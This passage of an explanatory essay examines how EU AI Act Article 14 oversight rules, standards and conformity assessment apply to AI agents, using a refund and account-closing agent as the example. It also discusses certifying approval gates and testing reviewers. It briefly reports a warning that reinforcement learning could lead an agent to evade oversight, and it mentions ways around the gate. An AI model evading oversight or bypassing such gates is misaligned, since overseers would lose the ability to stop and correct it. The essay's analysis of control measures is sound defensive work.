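The non-binding guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), doesn't define the term either. It recommends a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a business continuity plan for restoring the process. Immediate deactivation may not be enough for one of the guide's own examples, a smart insulin pump, because the user still needs insulin after somebody switches the AI system off. A safe state for the pump would have to include another way to get the right dose, which the continuity plan might provide. In the account-closing job, immediate deactivation could leave 40 customers locked out overnight.

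The guide distinguishes between having a human approve every action beforehand and having a human review actions afterwards. It generally recommends approval for high-risk uses, even when there are many actions. An agent that works between approvals fits neither description. Requiring approval for all 81 effects would stop the agent from acting between approvals, but the evidence on reviewers gives little reason to expect anyone to examine all 81 properly.

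AESIA recommends testing the reviewers. Its guide describes a "forced error" mode in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs, such as an unsuitable insulin dose, to see whether the doctor notices. The mode runs only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could cause a real one. That precaution is sensible for insulin, but for refunds the harness could make a planted request harmless whatever the reviewer answers, which would allow a more realistic test.

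### Many agents are not high-risk

"Agent" is not a legal category in the Act. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, explain that lawmakers chose to regulate AI systems by function, whatever their architecture. An agent meets the Act's definition of an AI system, but that alone doesn't make it high-risk. It becomes high-risk by one of two routes:

- It is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws, or is itself such a product, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. (Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a provider shows that a product meets legal requirements.) Some medical devices are an example.
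- Its intended purpose is on the list in Annex III, which covers specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that the Annex III list is exhaustive, so an agent can do serious damage without being classified as high-risk. In the taxonomy by Nannini and colleagues, a customer service agent that processes refunds normally falls only under transparency and data protection rules, but it may become high-risk if it is part of decisions on credit or insurance. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, while a coding agent that deploys software isn't automatically so.

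Suppose a public authority uses the account-closing software to close 40 dormant claims for welfare benefits. The model, the harness and the two approval gates are the same, but the agent is revoking essential public benefits, a use that is on the list. The system would probably be high-risk, and Article 14 would then apply in full.

Adding an approval gate wouldn't change this. Under the draft guidelines, human involvement cannot alter a system's purpose, so it doesn't affect whether that purpose is on the list. A provider can still claim an exemption for a system that does only a narrow procedural task, prepares material for a later assessment, or improves work a person has already completed, provided it doesn't profile people. The degree of human involvement can help prove that a system fits one of these descriptions. An agent that sorts the 40 files before an official examines each claim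 might qualify, but one that revokes all 40 after a single click almost certainly wouldn't.

Splitting the job between several agents doesn't avoid the high-risk classification either. If one agent assesses the claims and another closes them, the European Commission would treat the two agents as one system, because their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A component can remain exempt only if it is genuinely separable and its output doesn't materially influence the individual decisions.

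These guidelines are not final. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the consultation would run until July 23, 2026, and that adoption was scheduled for the end of the year.

The purpose-based approach lets providers predict reasonably well how a system will be classified before they sell it, but an agent's purpose is a poor guide to how much damage it can do. In November 2026 the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers issued a joint statement calling for stronger testing, oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). The last two criteria would cover many agents that Annex III omits. The statement is advisory and does not change the law.

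### Later deadlines and an unfinished standard

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready.

| Type of high-risk system | The rules apply from |
| --- | --- |
| Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems in products covered by Annex I | August 2, 2028 |
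| Older systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 at the latest |

A system already on the market by its deadline is exempt from the rules unless its design later changes significantly. A recruitment agent first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale without meeting Article 14, as long as the provider makes no significant change to its design. The exemption may not last long for agents whose providers replace the underlying model every few months, but the regulation does not specify whether a new model is a significant change in design.

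The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 should make Article 14 concrete. It covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the EU has listed a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. prEN 18229-1 would be an obvious place to define a safe state.

Nannini and colleagues worked from the January 2026 draft but could not quote it, because it was confidential and had not reached public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. The European standards bodies aimed to finish by the last quarter of 2026 and had agreed to skip a final vote for some of the most delayed drafts. Nannini and colleagues also cite a report by The Future Society, a policy organisation, which predicted that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

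Official guidance could fill the gap. The amended Act calls for European Commission guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, including Article 14. Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* reported in January 2026 that the Commission would develop guidance on high-risk systems that year. The Commission describes its regulatory considerations on agents as "only preliminary".

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports voluntary, industry-led standards and research on agent security and identity, so it doesn't impose a duty comparable to the one in Article 14.

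### Does the Act suit agents at all?

Lawmakers wrote most of the Act before agents came into wide use. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that it rests on three unstated assumptions: that a system has clear limits at deployment, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that each human participant has a well-defined role. An agent that chooses its own actions, uses other companies' tools and adapts as it works strains all three. They conclude that the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems that are supposed to operate largely without people.

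The text of Article 14 gives this argument some support. Overseers can interpret an agent's output only if they can follow what the agent is doing, and they can reverse the output only if a working reversal exists. Both conditions are easy to meet when a system produces a score that an official can accept or ignore, but much harder when an agent produces 81 effects in a few minutes, 40 of them emails.

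But one could also read these conditions as design requirements. If nobody can follow the agent at full speed, the provider has to slow it down or group its actions. If nobody can recall an email, the provider has to hold it in an outbox until a person has seen it. On this reading, the provider of an agent that no one can oversee has not complied with the Act, and the Act is working as it should.

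Nannini and colleagues are closer to this second view. They think the Act already addresses the risks of agents in principle, and that earlier legal criticism neglected the standards and product-safety procedures that would put it into practice. They still conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. They also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, could lead an agent to evade oversight.

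They advise starting with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. This would help the company with the 40 accounts more than debating what an agent is. It would include the sub-agent, the scheduled job and the payment key that stays valid until midnight.

The second view seems right for a single agent with a short list of tools, because staging and approving exact actions can make its work understandable and at least partly reversible. The first view is more convincing for an agent that browses freely and starts other agents. In both cases, legal interpretation alone isn't enough, because neither Article 14 nor AESIA's guide sets a minimum detection rate for reviewers, a maximum time to stop or a required holding time. Providers that want to comply have to choose these numbers themselves, and one can choose numbers that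 are much easier to meet than another's.

### Who assesses conformity

For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the assessor is the provider.

| System | Who assesses it before it goes on the market |
| --- | --- |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or official common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| All other systems in Annex III | The provider |
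| Systems in regulated products | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, often a notified body |
| Systems that are not high-risk | Nobody, under these rules |

A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess conformity. Some manufacturers of regulated products may assess conformity themselves, but the amended rules allow this only if they have applied standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

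The agent that closes benefit claims is in the second row. Its provider would document the system, check it against the requirements and declare that it conforms, and no outsider has to test the stop button first. As long as "safe state" has no official definition, the provider also decides what the stop button has to achieve. A market surveillance authority, which checks products already in use, can disagree later, but by then the agent may have closed thousands of claims.

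The European Union's 2026 regulation changes which authority supervises some agents. The EU's AI Office generally supervises an agent if the same company or corporate group develops both the agent and the general-purpose model it is built on. National authorities still supervise agents in several sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. They also supervise small firms that build agents on another company's model.

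The regulation also introduces a list of codes for the technologies a notified body is competent to assess. One code covers emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". Another covers generative AI systems, including those based on general-purpose models. Nearly every agent in this field uses such a model, so it is unclear when the first code would apply. Notified bodies might avoid this problem by applying for both codes, but the codes don't specify what an assessor of agents has to know.

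### When a change requires a new assessment

A conformity assessment covers the system as it was when assessed. The provider has to repeat it after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) of the Act defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose.

The definition doesn't mention models, tools or permissions. Applied to the agent that closes benefit claims, it would probably give these results:

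| Change | New assessment? |
| --- | --- |
| A new model version, within limits that the provider planned and tested | Probably not |
| An unplanned change of model, after which the agent asks for approval less often | Yes, because it affects oversight |
| A tool that looks up postal addresses | Probably not, unless it exposes the agent to text from outsiders |
| A tool that reclaims past payments | Yes, unless the first assessment covered it |
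| Permission to close 4,000 claims a day instead of 40 | Yes, if the oversight measures assumed that a person could check each claim |
| Use of the agent to rank job applicants | Yes, because the purpose is different |

Planning for changes is reasonable because a provider would otherwise have to repeat the whole procedure for every security fix. But it also gives the provider a reason to describe the planned changes as broadly as possible. A plan to "update the model periodically" might cover almost anything. It would be much more informative to name the tests each new version must pass, including the interruption runs and the reviewers' detection rate.

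The legal test is looser than the statistical one. A new model version resets the count of clean runs, but the legal assessment can remain valid if the provider foresaw the update. The company would then have a valid declaration of conformity but no direct evidence about the agent it is running.

An agent that stores memories between jobs may come to behave differently without anyone deciding to change it, even though its software is the same. Nannini and colleagues find it particularly difficult to distinguish expected adaptation from substantial modification in agents. To tell which has occurred, a provider has to record how the agent behaves and regularly compare that with how the assessed version behaved.

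A deployer can also take on the provider's duties by substantially modifying a high-risk system or giving another system a high-risk purpose. The authority that adapts the account-closing software for benefit claims would be in this position. The original supplier normally has to give the new provider documentation, technical access and information about known limitations. However, the 2026 regulation exempts suppliers that have clearly specified that their system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Many suppliers of general agents will presumably say this in their terms, and the authority would then have to assess software it knows little about.

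### A detailed proposal for certifying the gate

An assessor could certify the software that decides whether each action may run, rather than the agent itself. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) specifies what such software would have to do in EBL-Core, a conformance profile, or list of requirements that anyone can test a product against. EBL-Core resembles Wang's signed passes for exact actions, but it is meant to let different suppliers' software meet the same requirements.

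For a refund to customer 23, it would work like this:

1. A trusted record states the intent, for example to refund the balances of 40 named customers.
2. The agent submits one complete action, a refund of $31.50 to customer 23. The gate judges this action, not the plan that led to it.
3. The gate applies two sets of rules. The root policy contains fixed requirements, such as an employee's approval. The operational policy can add requirements for the job, such as no recent orders, but cannot weaken the root policy.
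4. The gate checks the evidence for each requirement. Evidence that is missing, expired, contradictory or of unknown status does not count.
5. If everything is in order, the gate creates an Execution Release Contract, a record that ties the decision to this exact action, the rules and the evidence. The record gives no power to act.
6. A separate component uses the record to issue a grant for one action. When the harness presents the grant, the software checks the conditions again and marks the grant as used.

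In the notation of Wu and colleagues, the decision in steps 3 to 5 is a function

$$\Gamma_K(P, I, x, Ev, Ctx, t) \rightarrow (d, r, \pi).$$

Here $K$ is the root policy, $P$ the operational policy, $I$ the intent, $x$ the action, $Ev$ the evidence, $Ctx$ the relevant context and $t$ the time. The outputs are the decision $d$, a reason code $r$ and a derivation $\pi$, which shows how the decision follows from the inputs. The same inputs must always give the same decision, so that another program can check the decision. The gate may allow the action only if the evidence for every requirement in $Q_K \cup Q_P$ is valid, where $Q_K$ and $Q_P$ are the evidence requirements of the root and operational policies.

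If the orders database is offline when the agent proposes the refund, the gate cannot check whether customer 23 has placed an order, so it refuses the refund. A language model in the same position might treat the customer as still dormant.

Wu and colleagues built a small version for financial transfers and tested it in several ways:

| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 34 fixed cases with a known correct decision | All 34 correct |
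| 15 checks of altered actions and of the life of a grant | All 15 correct |
| 100 trials in which 32 requests tried to use one grant at the same moment | Exactly one request succeeded in each trial |
| 100 trials in which someone revoked a grant while a request tried to use it | All ended in a permitted final state |

The third test matters for the double refund because it shows that a burst of repeated requests cannot use one approval twice. The fourth is like the case where an employee presses "stop" just as a refund is going out. Either the revocation arrives first and the refund doesn't run, or the refund has already used the grant.

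These tests check the logic well, but they are small. If the trials are independent, the usual statistical bound for 100 trials without a failure rules out only failure rates above about 3%. The grants were held in one computer's memory, so the tests don't cover a crash or two data centres that disagree. The same team, which works for a security company, wrote the specification, the gate and the program that checks the gate's decisions. Wu and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether gates from independent developers would agree.

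They also say conformity would not establish that the intent record matches what the employee wanted, that the evidence is true, that the agent has no route around the gate, or that the payment provider carries out the approved action. For example, a faulty import that makes an active customer look dormant would pass every check.

A conforming gate can also stop in an unsafe state. Suppose the software has used the grant for the 17th refund, but not the one for the 17th email, when the employee presses "stop". It revokes the email's grant, as it should. Customer 17 now has a refund but no email explaining it, and the 40 accounts may still be locked. EBL-Core applies to single actions, so a certifier who wanted to cover Article 14(4)(e) would have to add requirements about what is left unfinished after a stop.

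### Four things to certify

| What the certificate covers | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model | How often the model proposed harmful actions, or asked when it should, in stated tests | The tools, permissions and data it will have in use |
| The gate software | That the gate follows its rules and allows each approval to work once | Whether the rules are right and every action passes through the gate |
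| The reviewing organisation | That its reviewers caught a measured share of planted errors, and that someone answers at night | Errors unlike the planted ones |
| The whole deployment | That this agent, with these tools and people, passed its interruption and recovery tests | Whatever changes after the tests |

A certificate for the model would be convenient because thousands of companies could rely on it, but it would be the least informative about what happens between approvals. Whether customer 17 gets two refunds, for example, depends heavily on whether the payment provider recognises repeated requests, which isn't a property of the model. The Act partly reflects this distinction by regulating general-purpose models separately from the systems that other companies build on them.

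The gate is the easiest part to certify because its rules are exact and its decisions are repeatable. Its certificate can also remain valid when the model changes, if the gate's guarantees hold for any model's proposals. But buyers may read too much into the certificate. A company could advertise its certified gate even after giving the agent a second payment key, meant for emergencies, that bypasses the gate.

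Certifying the reviewing organisation is the least developed idea, even though reviewers have the worst measured results of any component. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and the draft standard for it, prEN 18286, completed its public enquiry in January 2026. That standard applies to the provider, but the people who approve actions usually work for the deployer.

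A certificate for reviewers could be quite simple. Suppose it states that a team catches at least 90% of wrong refunds, with 95% confidence. The assessor would need 29 planted errors if the team catches all of them, because

$$0.9^{29} \approx 0.047,$$

so a team that catches exactly 90% would pass less than 5% of the time. If the team may miss one, the assessor needs 46. The test is strict, since even a team that catches 95% has only about a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row. It also assumes that the errors are independent and realistic, and that the reviewers don't know when the test is taking place. An assessor would probably have to repeat it at intervals, because staff leave and attention declines.

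The company and its customers care about the deployment, which is the hardest thing to certify. The assessor has to examine the gate, the reviewers, the payment provider's handling of late requests and the recovery drill together. The result applies to only one company and may no longer be valid once the agent gets a new tool. For a refund agent with a $200 limit, a full assessment could easily cost more than the errors it prevents. It makes more sense for an agent that revokes benefits or runs part of a power grid, but the Act leaves the benefits agent to the provider's own judgement.

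An assessor could reduce the cost by reusing a certificate for the gate and testing only what is specific to the deployment. The certificate for the account-closing job would then have to name the model version, tools, refund limits, payment provider and reviewing team, and state how long the company can leave the system alone after a stop. The deployment in the earlier drill, where the owner of the locked accounts was asleep, would have failed that last requirement even with a certified gate.
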